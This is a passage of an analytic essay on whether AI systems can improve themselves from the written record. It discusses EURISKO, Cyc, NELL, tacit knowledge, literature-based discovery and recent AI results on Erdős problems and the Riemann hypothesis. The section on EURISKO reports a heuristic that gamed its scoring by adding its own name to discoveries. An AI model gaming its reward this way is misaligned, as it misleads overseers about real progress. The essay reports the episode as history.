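Lenat did much of the work himself. About every 12 hours of machine time, he read the results, deleted heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded the ones he understood and liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and the program 40%, and thought neither could have won alone. He did not report a run without his pruning, so the split is only his impression.

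Traveller is an unusually clear example of how a record can imply an answer without stating it. The rulebooks held everything that determined which fleet would win, and every entrant could read them. Most entrants still brought about twenty big ships, which the game's designers had also found to be best in their own computer model. The winning design followed from the rules, but no page stated it, and EURISKO needed 1,300 hours of computing to find it. A system that only retrieves information can return only what the record states. If the written record merely implies how to build a better AI system, something else has to work out the implications.

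Real engineering is also harder than Traveller, because no set of books implies everything about how a physical device or a trained model will behave. Lenat said that EURISKO had mostly found loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on the crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100 people, which was enough for the ship to fight on as before.

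### How EURISKO stalled

EURISKO did less well in most other subjects. In elementary mathematics, it considered about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours and rated 200 of them interesting. Eleven were valuable new heuristics, but none was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. The program could also edit its control code, which determined what it worked on next, but these edits always caused bugs. It also made small substitutions elsewhere in its code, such as replacing an equality test with a faster one. Most of these were mistakes, but a few were improvements.

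It also found ways to score well without doing anything useful. One new heuristic quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. To prevent such exploits, he had to put a small part of the code beyond the reach of the program's own rules.

It is hard to say exactly when EURISKO stopped making progress. Lenat's 1983 paper is optimistic and reports that the program was producing more valid heuristics than before. By 1987 he was writing about what had "ultimately doomed" it. He gave no figures for a decline like those for AM, so the evidence is mainly his own later judgement. Outsiders could not easily check that judgement because, according to LessWrong's wiki, the source code was found only after his death in August 2023, in the archives of the Stanford AI Laboratory.

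### Why it stalled

The people who studied AM and EURISKO disagreed about what had gone wrong, and their explanations have different implications for the first premise. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1983), Lenat and Brown wrote that AM had apparently reached its limit because it could not discover powerful new heuristics. EURISKO had recently had some success at this, but it had proved much harder than Lenat expected. Lenat and Brown attributed the difficulty to representation, the form in which a program stores its concepts.

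AM stored each mathematical concept as a short program in Lisp. Its definition of a set of sets, for example, checked that something was a set and that each of its members was a set. If you replace "set" with "list", you get another sensible concept. Small edits to short Lisp programs often produce useful mathematics because Lisp is so closely related to mathematics. As AM went on, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small edits stopped producing useful concepts.

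Heuristics were worse, because a single heuristic's conditions or actions could fill more than a page of code. When Lenat let the heuristics edit each other in this form, the results were terrible "time after time". Over several years he split their code among dozens of specialised slots, which reduced the average piece from 60 lines to three, and the same editing operations began to produce valid heuristics. But each new subject needed new kinds of slot. Lenat and Brown wrote, in a passage reprinted in the blog post *Doug Lenat* (2023), that devising a suitable representation was as serious a part of the bottleneck as building tools for people to enter knowledge.

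This diagnosis has the best evidence, since Lenat got better results by changing the representation while keeping the operations the same. It explains why EURISKO's predecessors failed and why EURISKO worked when it did. It explains less well why EURISKO later stalled, unless the program was creating new slots too slowly.

Ken Haase, who rebuilt parts of both programs at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought that Lenat's picture of discovery as a search was incomplete. Haase saw discovery as a cycle in which a program examines its concepts, forms new ones, and then uses these as the vocabulary for the next round. If the program can't use its new concepts in this way, the cycle breaks, however good the concepts are.

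Haase's main example is CANONIZE, the heuristic that took AM from sets to numbers. AM had found that two lists can be the same size without being equal. CANONIZE looked for a standard form that would make any two lists of the same size equal, and found one by replacing every element with the same token, T. A list of five things became five Ts, and Lenat named these lists "Numbers". AM used CANONIZE only once. The heuristic could recognise only a few fixed ways in which lists can differ, and the new lists did not have the structure it needed, so it could not, for instance, go on to group numbers by their remainders.

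Haase's account would explain why the heuristics that Lenat added to AM helped so little. To test it, Haase wrote a program called Cyrano, which represents the number five as the class of all five-element lists so that it can then divide and combine such classes. But by 1987 Cyrano had not advanced far enough to show whether this kept discovery going.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, gave a more general explanation in "Recursion, Magic", an essay in his book-length debate with Hanson and colleagues. He thought that EURISKO changed itself either blindly or by simple rules, and that too few of the changes led to further improvements. The program lacked what he called insight, abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search.

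Yudkowsky's diagnosis is hard to test, because "insight" comes close to meaning whatever would have made the program work. It does fit what language models have since added to candidate search. They propose code changes that are far more likely to work than EURISKO's edits, and they learned to do this largely from text. If that ability counts as insight, much of it can come from the written record, and the diagnosis is a weaker objection to the first premise than it looks.

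Lenat eventually attributed EURISKO's limits to a lack of knowledge. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) wrote that the program needed a large share of the things that everyone knows. They had expected the limit to be computing time, and had hoped it would be the need to learn new representations. They compared the program to a campfire that goes out because it is too small and too far from the nearest trees.

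This diagnosis is the only one of the four that directly supports the first premise. Lenat had already proposed two others, a lack of heuristics and then a poor representation, so his authority counts for less here. An experiment that gave EURISKO far more knowledge and changed nothing else could have distinguished between the diagnoses. According to LessWrong's wiki, Lenat started Cyc to supply EURISKO with general knowledge, but no one seems to have published a run of the two together.

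### Cyc and the forecast

Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had helped create expert systems, argued that programs perform well mainly because of the knowledge they contain. Their main evidence was Dendral, a program from the 1960s that works out the structure of a molecule. Given the formula C₂₀H₄₃N, it had to find the arrangement of atoms in a particular sample. The table shows how many structures remained possible after the programmers added each source of knowledge. The last column, which is not in the paper, converts these counts into the number of yes-or-no choices left.

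| Source of knowledge added | Structures left | Bits still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 | 25.4 |
| How many bonds each atom forms | 14,715,814 | 23.8 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectrometry | 1,284,792 | 20.3 |
| Basic principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 | 20.0 |
| Rules for interpreting magnetic resonance data | 1 | 0 |

Lenat and Feigenbaum point out that matching Dendral's 43-million-fold reduction in search without the chemists' knowledge would take something like 43 million processors. But 20 of the 25 bits of that reduction came from the last step, which used the chemists' rules for interpreting magnetic resonance data. Those rules are useless until somebody measures the sample. The example supports the claim that knowledge makes data far more valuable, but it doesn't show that knowledge could have replaced the data.

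Lenat began Cyc in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. He and his staff went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence and wrote down, in a formal language, what the author had assumed readers already knew. If an article says that a process consumes coke to turn ore into metal, the reader can infer that the coke and the ore are each worth less than the metal. Writers leave such things out because stating them would insult or confuse the reader. Cyc therefore started from the idea that the written record omits much of what an intelligent system needs.

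Lenat and Feigenbaum forecast that AI would develop in three stages. People would first build a large, broad knowledge base by hand. Once it was big enough, the system could learn faster by reading. When the system reached the frontier of human knowledge, it would have nothing left to read and would have to learn by discovery, "carrying out research and development projects". They expected the first two stages to take about a decade each and the whole programme about three decades.

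They thought the knowledge base would need fewer than a million frames, which are records with slots much like EURISKO's, and that building it would take about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade. The figure of a million came from rough estimates that happened to agree. One came from multiplying 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 frames each. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made another by assuming that people form four long-term memories an hour over the 200,000 hours from birth to adulthood, which comes to about 800,000.

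The forecast resembles the affirmative case in that a system learns from what people have written and then improves on it. But even Lenat and Feigenbaum, who put more weight on knowledge than almost anyone, thought that reading would take a system only as far as the frontier of human knowledge. They expected discovery to accelerate as the system learned more, though they admitted that nobody would know whether it would speed up or slow down beyond the frontier until a program got there.

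Cyc reached roughly the planned size, but the reading stage did not follow. In a 1995 article in *Communications of the ACM*, Lenat reported that about 100 person-years of work had produced some 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written axioms. These are not quite the same units as the frames in the forecast, but the numbers are of the same order. In 2005, more than twenty years after the project began, Cynthia Matuszek and colleagues at Cycorp, which Lenat had founded to continue the work, described a program that turned gaps in Cyc's knowledge into Google queries and tried to extract the answers. They called it initial work on helping people enter knowledge.

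The hand-coding went on for four decades. In a critical 2025 obituary for the project, the essayist Yuxi Liu estimated that it had taken 2,000 person-years and $200 million and accumulated about 30 million assertions. This was ten times the labour and four times the money forecast. Cyc found commercial and government users, but people still had to teach it by writing axioms, and it did not reach the stage of independent discovery.

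This counts strongly against the forecast but only moderately against the first premise. Thirty million hand-written assertions are a tiny fraction of what people have written, and a defender can say that Cyc had too little knowledge, or had it in too rigid a form. Language models give this reply some support. They reached something like the reading stage without a hand-coded seed. They also picked up much of the common sense that Lenat thought nobody had written down, presumably because enough text hints at it. So Lenat may have been right that a system needs a great deal of general knowledge but wrong about how it must acquire it.

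### NELL

In January 2010, a group at Carnegie Mellon led by Tom Mitchell started NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, a program that went straight to the reading stage. It ran day and night, and had to extract facts from the web and learn to extract them better than it had the day before.

Andrew Carlson and colleagues described the design of NELL in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (2010). They gave it 123 categories, such as cities and companies, and 55 relations, such as which team plays which sport, with 10 to 15 examples of each. It also had a collection of 500 million web pages. One component learned phrases that often appear around members of a category, such as "mayor of X" for cities. Another learned to extract items from lists and tables, a third classified words by features such as their endings, and a fourth looked for rules for inferring new facts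 from old ones. NELL accepted a candidate fact as a belief if one component assigned it high confidence or several components agreed on it. It then retrained the components on the enlarged set of beliefs.

This design risks drift, in which a program learns from its own mistakes as though they were facts and so makes more of them. To limit drift, NELL used constraints between categories. Nothing could be both a city and a person, for example, and a mayor had to be the mayor of a city. After 67 days it had 242,453 new beliefs, and Carlson and colleagues estimated that 74% were correct. NELL had kept up its rate of learning, but the accuracy of new beliefs had fallen from about 90% in the first third of the run to 71% in the second and 57% in the last.

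In October 2010 Steve Lohr described one such failure in the *New York Times*. NELL classified baked goods well until it labelled "Internet cookies" as one of them. It had processed the sentence "I deleted my Internet cookies", so it treated "I deleted my files" as evidence that files were probably baked goods too. Mitchell called the result an avalanche of mistakes. He corrected the error by hand and restarted that part of the learning.

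For its first six months NELL ran almost unaided. It did well on most categories and relations but badly on about a quarter of them. From June 2010 the researchers spent about five minutes every two weeks checking each category and relation and correcting the obvious mistakes. By October the program had about 390,000 beliefs with an estimated accuracy of 87%. This small amount of human attention seems to have helped a lot, but the figures don't show how much of the result came from it, because the researchers were also improving the program.

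NELL later accumulated far more beliefs. Mitchell and colleagues reported over 80 million in *Never-Ending Learning* (2015) and about 120 million in a later version of the article in 2018. Most of these were candidate beliefs with low confidence, and only about 2.8 million had high confidence.

NELL improved itself recursively in a limited way, because new beliefs made it better at finding further beliefs. But what it learned about the world was no help in redesigning the program. For example, it picked out noun phrases by a fixed procedure, which no number of facts about cities or baked goods could change. Mitchell and colleagues listed this as one of the main limits and hoped that later versions would open more of the program to learning.

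NELL is not a fair basis for judging every system that reads the web. Its beliefs were short statements such as "tea is served with biscuits", and nobody designs a learning algorithm from statements of that kind. Modern language models are trained on research papers and source code. NELL is better evidence about systems that learn from their own output, because its accuracy fell even though it always had access to pages that contradicted its mistakes. It could not reliably identify which information in its corpus was correct.

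### Knowledge that nobody has written down

A more basic objection to the first premise is that some of the necessary knowledge is not recorded. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the classic statement of this view in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell." People who can ride a bicycle usually can't explain how they keep their balance, and an explanation from physics would not teach anyone else to ride. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi described a machine for blowing light bulbs that he had seen in Hungary. It failed for a whole year to produce a single flawless bulb, although an identical machine was working well in Germany.

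The sociologist Harry Collins found the same thing in a study of British laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser in the early 1970s. The Canadian inventors had published the design, but no laboratory succeeded from the articles alone. Every laboratory that succeeded had personal contact with somebody who already had a working laser. Even the inventors did not know which details mattered. The length of a particular wire could decide whether the laser worked, and people who had never thought about the wire could not have mentioned it in an article.

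Chip manufacture is the most relevant example for AI. When the Taiwanese company TSMC built a factory in Arizona, it sent hundreds of American recruits to train in Taiwan for a year or more. In 2023 it postponed the start of production by a year and blamed a shortage of skilled workers, although local trade unions disputed this. TSMC had all its own documents but still chose to send people to Taiwan. A system with access to every document about chips might therefore be unable to make better ones. It could still improve its software on existing chips, so the objection limits self-improvement but doesn't rule it out.

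The case for relying on the written record is much stronger in AI research than in lasers or chips. Most of the work consists of writing code and running it. The code is a complete description of the procedure, software keeps a history of every change to it, and training runs produce logs automatically. Even craft knowledge is sometimes published. When Google trained its language model PaLM in 2022, the error jumped suddenly on about twenty occasions. The engineers reported that they restarted from about 100 steps before each jump and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of data. They couldn't fully explain why this worked, but anyone can follow the recipe. In the same year Meta published the logbook of a similar model, OPT-175B, whose engineers had to restart training by hand at least 35 times in two months.

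Published papers are less complete. The machine-learning researcher Edward Raff tried to reproduce the results of 255 papers from their text, without using the original code, and reported in 2019 that he had succeeded with 63.5%. He also sent questions about 50 of the papers to their authors. He reproduced about 85% of the papers whose authors replied and about 4% of the rest. Part of this difference may be because authors who reply also write clearer papers. Still, the result closely resembles what Collins found with the lasers. The authors could mostly state the missing details when asked, so these details are easier to recover than the skill of riding a bicycle.

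The public record also lacks details of the most advanced work. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training data or training method, citing competition and safety. A system that could read the whole web would not find these details there, but one inside OpenAI might find most of them in the company's code and internal messages. The first premise is therefore more plausible for an AI developer's own system than for a search engine limited to public material.

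Private records have gaps too. They show what people did more reliably than why they did it, and they are probably worst at recording what people decided not to try. A researcher who looks at a graph for a few seconds and abandons an experiment may leave no trace of the reason. This gap should shrink somewhat as AI agents do more of the work, because they write out many of their intermediate steps and a laboratory can store them all, including the failures. But the reasons staff never put into words would still be missing.

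## Whether new ideas can come from rearranging old ones

Even a complete record of what people know would leave out improvements that nobody has thought of yet. The second premise of the affirmative case is that a system can derive these by recombining what the record contains. EURISKO's winning fleet in the game Traveller showed that a rulebook can imply a design it doesn't describe, but Traveller had complete rules, and medicine and mathematics offer harder tests.

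### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, argued that the scientific literature contains "undiscovered public knowledge". Suppose papers in one field link A to B, and papers in another link B to C. If nobody reads both sets of papers, people may not notice that A could affect C, even though all the evidence is in print.

Swanson's first example was Raynaud's syndrome, in which the small blood vessels of the fingers go into spasm in the cold. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a tool for finding such links, sets out the chain:

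1. A search for papers on Raynaud's turned up a few reports that patients' blood was unusually viscous and their red blood cells unusually stiff.
2. A search for papers on these blood factors, leaving out any whose title mentioned Raynaud's, showed that fish oil in the diet made blood less viscous and red cells more flexible.
3. Fish oil might therefore help people with Raynaud's.

*A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* describes a further link through blood platelets, which tend to clump together in Raynaud's patients and clump less in people who take fish oil. Swanson had no medical training. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* notes that he was a mathematician and information scientist, and that he later connected magnesium with migraine in the same way.

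A clinical test appeared three years later, in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). Doctors randomly assigned 32 patients to fish oil or olive oil, and neither the doctors nor the patients knew who was taking which. After six weeks, the median time before an attack in the cold had risen from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes in the fish-oil group. Only patients with primary Raynaud's, the form not caused by another disease, benefited. Among them, the doctors could not bring on an attack at later visits in five of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. These are small numbers. The doctors gave a physiological reason for the trial, so they may have had the idea without Swanson.

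This supports the second premise. Swanson reached a new and partly correct medical hypothesis by reading alone. But his chain of reasoning didn't distinguish primary from secondary Raynaud's, and researchers had to test fish oil on patients to find that it helped with only one of them.

Swanson also picked this link out of a great many. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a program that generated indirect links from Raynaud's automatically. Fish oil came 1,025th when the program ranked them by the number of intermediate concepts they shared, and 1,512th under a more refined statistical measure. The comparison is a little unfair, because Swanson had not started from the disease and looked for any possible treatment. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* used only medical records from before 1986 and trained a classifier to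 discard unhelpful intermediate concepts. The classifier, together with a filter for the type of concept, moved fish oil from 128th to 45th.

If each candidate needs a clinical trial as long as the 17-week one for fish oil, testing even 45 of them one after another would take nearly 15 years. Testing 1,025 would take more than three centuries.

### More combinations than anyone can test

In "Recombinant Growth" (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman modelled economic growth by assuming that any two existing ideas can combine into a possible new one, and that a certain share of these combinations are useful. With n ideas there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 ideas make 499,500 pairs.

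If 1% of pairs are useful, testing all 499,500 would yield 4,995 new ideas, which could then combine with the old ideas and with each other. The table shows three rounds of this process for a laboratory that can test 1,000 pairs a day.

| Round | Ideas at the start | Untested pairs | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 499,500 | 500 days |
| 2 | 5,995 | 17.5 million | 48 years |
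| 3 | about 181,000 | 16.3 billion | 45,000 years |

The number of possible combinations soon stops mattering. A laboratory that tests 1,000 pairs a day at a 1% success rate gets ten new ideas a day, whether it has a thousand ideas to combine or a million. Weitzman concluded that the capacity to turn possible ideas into usable ones ultimately limits growth. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, an opinion article from late 2026, makes a similar point about mathematics, where AI could generate hundreds of thousands of theorem variations that add very little.

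As in the 50-bit example, knowledge can still improve the choice of what to test. If wide reading raises the success rate from 1% to 10%, the same laboratory gets 100 new ideas a day.

The model can't show that recombination works, because its success rate is an assumption. That rate could also fall as researchers use up the easy combinations, and progress would then slow even with unlimited testing.

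### Finding solutions and discovering them

Judging whether a system has produced something new requires a record of what was already known. The problems of Paul Erdős come unusually close to providing one. Erdős published more than 1,500 papers and left many conjectures scattered through them and elsewhere. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects these conjectures on a website and marks each as solved or open. When an AI system produces a solution to a problem listed as open, mathematicians can look for an older solution. If they find one, the system may only have retrieved it. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) described answers to these problems as AI's greatest successes in mathematics.

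In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced on social media that its model GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers. Weil deleted the post after Bloom, whose site lists the problems, called it a "dramatic misrepresentation". Bloom's label "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution.

*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) gave a more careful account a month later. In it, the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke listed the ten problems as ones whose published solutions they had located, along with ten others on which the literature contained noteworthy partial progress. At the time the site listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them as open. Sawhney and Sellke explained that solutions could lie forgotten for decades because they were as scattered as the problems.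 A good search system therefore had a backlog of answers to find, but finding them did not involve recombining ideas. One of the ten problems with partial progress, which concerns sums of two cubes, was still open in August 2026.

In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro produced its own proofs for several Erdős problems. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), some of these problems turned out to have earlier solutions. Problem 397 had appeared in a 2012 test used to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

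By contrast, *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes Problem 728 as the first Erdős problem recognised as solved autonomously by an AI system with no earlier solution in the literature. A forum member known as KoishiChan, who had a good record of finding earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, searched for one and found nothing. Even so, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* classes the problem as minor and attributes the solution to known methods. The solution is therefore a good example of recombination in Swanson's sense, because it used published methods to reach an unpublished result.

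Tests of Google DeepMind's mathematical agent Aletheia give a rough idea of how often it finds new solutions and how often it locates old ones. Researchers ran it on 700 conjectures from Bloom's site and had experts check its most promising answers. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI systems that write formal proofs, reports that the project dealt with 13 problems, five through apparently new solutions and eight by locating old ones. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives the split as four and nine. The difference may be due to somebody finding an older proof for one of the problems, which could change any count of this kind.

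*From Solvers to Research* also summarises a public, volunteer-maintained register of AI activity on Erdős problems. It gives two counts for each class, which the table shows as a range.

| Class of contribution | Entries | Comparable results in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| AI working alone | 57–61 | Nobody has found any |
| AI working alone, with literature found later | 24–25 | People found them afterwards |
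| AI building on literature | 37–38 | Known beforehand |
| People and AI together | 116–132 | Varies |
| Literature search | 77–84 | The search was the contribution |

By the lower counts, the first two classes contain 81 entries that might have looked unprecedented, and 24 of them, about three in ten, turned out to have a counterpart in the literature. The true share could be higher, because nobody can prove that no earlier solution exists. Still, the register contains dozens of results that retrieval does not seem to explain.

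### Epoch's test on 68 open problems

Successes that people choose to announce are weak evidence of how often a system fails. To measure this, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI models the same 68 conjectures in September 2026. Tom Adamczewski works at the research organisation Epoch AI. Bloom selected the conjectures from 652 open problems, looking for ones whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Most had received a lot of attention, so they were less likely than obscure problems to have an overlooked solution.

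Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, for $218 and $247, and the other four models settled none. Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets. Across all attempts, which cost over $220,000, Astra settled five conjectures. It failed in all 172 completed attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures.

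The oldest of the five, for example, concerns sets of numbers, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which every selection has a different total. Erdős asked how small the largest number in such a set can be if the set has n members. Powers of two make it half of 2^n, and the best known construction had reduced this to about 22% of 2^n. In 1931 Erdős conjectured that the fraction could not fall below some fixed limit above zero. Astra proved that it can be as small as one likes, though the proof doesn't show how large the set must be. Astra used linear algebra to construct a sequence of matrices with special properties, then built the sets from them. Bloom found the argument more natural when he restated it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points.

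Both are standard tools, so this looks like a new result made from known parts. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that solutions to open problems often arrange existing techniques in a new way, and that experts may need a long time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged one. It is also hard to say what makes two proofs different. Astra disproved another conjecture, problem 74, in all six attempts, and on a first look the attempts seemed to contain three distinct arguments. If the model had been reproducing one hidden solution from its training text, we would expect less variety.

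Adamczewski and Bloom also gave the models an offline copy of 476,000 mathematics papers. In OEIS Open, a similar benchmark of conjectures about number sequences, adding such a copy had made no difference to accuracy. The models had presumably been trained on many of the papers, so the result suggests only that models gain little from looking things up in literature they have already learned from, at least for problems like these.

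### From the zeta function to Valiant's conjecture

Larger results followed, though mathematicians have had less time to understand them. Several concern the zeta function, which Bernhard Riemann used in 1859 to study how prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis is that all its zeros, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a particular line.

In August 2026 Anthropic's model Claude raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line to 67.2%. Anthropic presented the result as an extension of mathematicians' earlier ideas. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that did not work and delegated the vetting to 60 other copies of itself. A mathematician might have needed years to reject that many. This process is close to Weitzman's picture, with hundreds of plausible combinations for each one that succeeds.

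OpenAI's proof of a conjecture in quantum computing, like the fish-oil discovery, combines work from separate fields. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen writes that the proof starts where his own paper left off and gets further by using techniques that are probably known "in some collective fashion" to specialists in two other areas of mathematics. He also found a leap of intuition in the argument that he could not easily explain, so the combining was not mechanical.

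On 6 October OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, said in the Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that the proof used many things that people had "toyed with" but had not managed to put together.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis itself, and released 17 million lines of Lean. Independent groups confirmed the next day that the proof was valid. Keating's first impression was that this proof was completely different. Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* quotes Brian Conrey, a specialist on the hypothesis, as doubting that "any human was about to find this".

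Until somebody understands why the theorem is true, it is too early to say whether the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a new idea or a new arrangement of old ones. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, had said in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between two areas that nobody had connected (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The second would be recombination, and Alpöge's own account leans towards it (summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). He started in a simpler mathematical setting and guided the search to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. But he had not yet mastered all the mathematics involved, and McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026)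 quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of Valiant's conjecture, a 47-year-old problem about which mathematical expressions computers can evaluate efficiently. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that several of the new results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, and infers that AI is now creating general mathematical tools as well as solving separate problems. A reusable framework would be harder to dismiss as rearrangement than any single proof, but specialists still need to check the claim. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that Anthropic said no human mathematician had checked its proof. A proof checker can confirm that an argument is valid, but not that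 its ideas are new.

One of OpenAI's further papers bears directly on AI, because training a language model consists largely of multiplying matrices. The paper claims that the time needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows, at best, in proportion to n^2.25, and gives a method that achieves this. The theoretically fastest methods known before were too slow to be worth using on matrices of practical size, so this one may not speed anything up. If it did speed up training, a system would have derived an improvement to AI from existing mathematics without running any training experiments.

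### Ideas for AI research

The Transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models, is a good example of recombination in AI research. When Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced it in 2017, attention, residual connections and layer normalisation had all appeared in earlier papers. Their main step was to build a translation system around attention, without the recurrent networks that others had combined it with. They knew it worked because they trained it, and the larger version took three and a half days on eight processors.

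Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, propose a systematic way to derive new methods for self-improving AI agents from existing ones. They describe each existing method by nine design choices, such as which part of the agent changes, who proposes the change and what feedback decides whether to keep it. Untried combinations of these choices suggest new methods. They also look for ideas to borrow from older machine learning. SkillAdam, for example, takes its rule for revising an agent's written instructions from Adam, a standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights.

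The survey gives short lists of options for five of the nine choices: six for what changes, three for who changes it, three for how versions build on each other, three for when improvement takes place and four for what triggers it. These five choices alone give 648 combinations to build and test.

The best-known study of whether an AI system can pick out good combinations of old ideas is from 2024 and is now mainly of historical interest. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto at Stanford had 49 researchers write proposals for work on language models, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write others on the same topics. 79 researchers reviewed the proposals without knowing which were which, and gave the AI ones an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ones 4.84. But only about 200 of the 4,000 short ideas that the model generated on a topic were distinct, so it was exploring far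 fewer combinations than its source material made possible.

In 2025 the same group randomly assigned AI and human proposals to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper on the results. Blind reviewers then scored the papers. Scores fell more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on every main measure, including novelty, and the human ideas scored higher on many of them. The original reviewers had apparently rated how promising the ideas sounded.

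Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi at the Indian Institute of Science found another reason to doubt the first scores. In a 2025 study, they asked 13 experts to check 50 AI-written research proposals specifically for similarities to earlier work. The experts judged that 24% of the proposals closely paraphrased or borrowed heavily from existing papers without crediting them. A reviewer who calls an idea novel may not know the paper it came from, the same mistake OpenAI made with the Erdős problems.

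Developers have since replaced these models several times, and the mathematics of 2026 suggests that newer ones would do better. But the results still show why novelty ratings are weak evidence for the second premise. An idea that seems new to every reviewer may be old, and even a new idea may fail.

### How much a closed program can add

There is also a theoretical argument that rearranging information can never add much to it. Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist who works on data compression, applied the argument to self-improving programs in 2008, and Roman Yampolskiy, who studies the limits of AI, took it up in 2015.

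The argument measures the information in a program by its algorithmic complexity, K, the same shortest-program length as in Silva's theorem. Suppose a program p₀ rewrites itself again and again by fixed rules, with no randomness and no data from outside. After n rounds it has become pₙ. Anyone who wants to reproduce pₙ needs only p₀, the number n and a short instruction to run p₀ for n rounds. It takes about log₂ n bits to write down n, so, leaving out some smaller terms:

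K(pₙ) ≤ K(p₀) + log₂ n

For a million rounds, log₂ n is about 20, so the program can gain only about 20 bits of algorithmic information, less than it takes to store three letters of text. If intelligence depends on how much information a program contains, a closed program can hardly improve itself.

The derivation is sound, but the quantity it measures is quite far from useful knowledge. A file of a million random coin tosses has a complexity of about a million bits, yet nobody learns anything from it. The measure also undervalues proofs. A short program could list every possible Lean proof in order of length until it reached one of the Riemann hypothesis. The complexity of that proof is then no greater than the length of the program plus the statement of the hypothesis, even if the proof has millions of lines. By this measure, mathematicians would learn almost nothing from it. The measure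 ignores how long the program would have to run, which is nearly all that matters in practice.

DeepMind's AlphaZero, a more general successor to AlphaGo Zero, is a clear example of what a closed process can gain. David Silver and colleagues reported in 2018 that it began with the rules of chess and a network with random weights, then played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, using some 5,000 specialised chips. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, winning 155 and losing 6. Its training took 700,000 steps, so Mahoney's bound allows a gain of about 19 bits, provided its random numbers came from a short seed. The rules of chess already determined the best move in every position, and training converted some of what they implied into a network that could find a good move within seconds.

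In January 2026 Marc Finzi and colleagues proposed a measure of information that counts the structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. On this measure, unlike on Mahoney's, a fixed computation can create information, because it can let the observer learn patterns that it couldn't learn before.

Hector Zenil restated the pessimistic argument in the same month, in a form that applies more directly to language models. He argued that a model trained increasingly on its own output will lose variety and drift away from the truth as the share of outside data shrinks towards zero. NELL's falling accuracy was a small example of such drift. AlphaZero avoided it despite training entirely on its own games, because the rules of chess decided every result correctly. So Zenil's argument is strongest where a system has no reliable check on its output.

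Mahoney's bound does rule out a closed program learning facts that its starting material does not imply, such as which patients fish oil will help. This limits recombination in medicine or chip manufacture far more than in AI research. A training run is a computation on recorded data, so the data, the code and the random seed already imply its outcome. A better training method also doesn't have to contain much information. The programmer Andrej Karpathy published a basic program of about 600 lines for training a language model, and a valuable change to such a program could be very short. The second premise is therefore largely right for AI research, in that the written record probably implies many improvements that nobody has found. But confirming one usually still takes a training run.

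## Telling an improvement from a mistake

A system that derives possible improvements from the written record still has to find out which of them work, and the third premise of the affirmative case is that it can. An evaluator is anything that makes this judgement, whether a test, a proof checker, an experiment, another model or a person.

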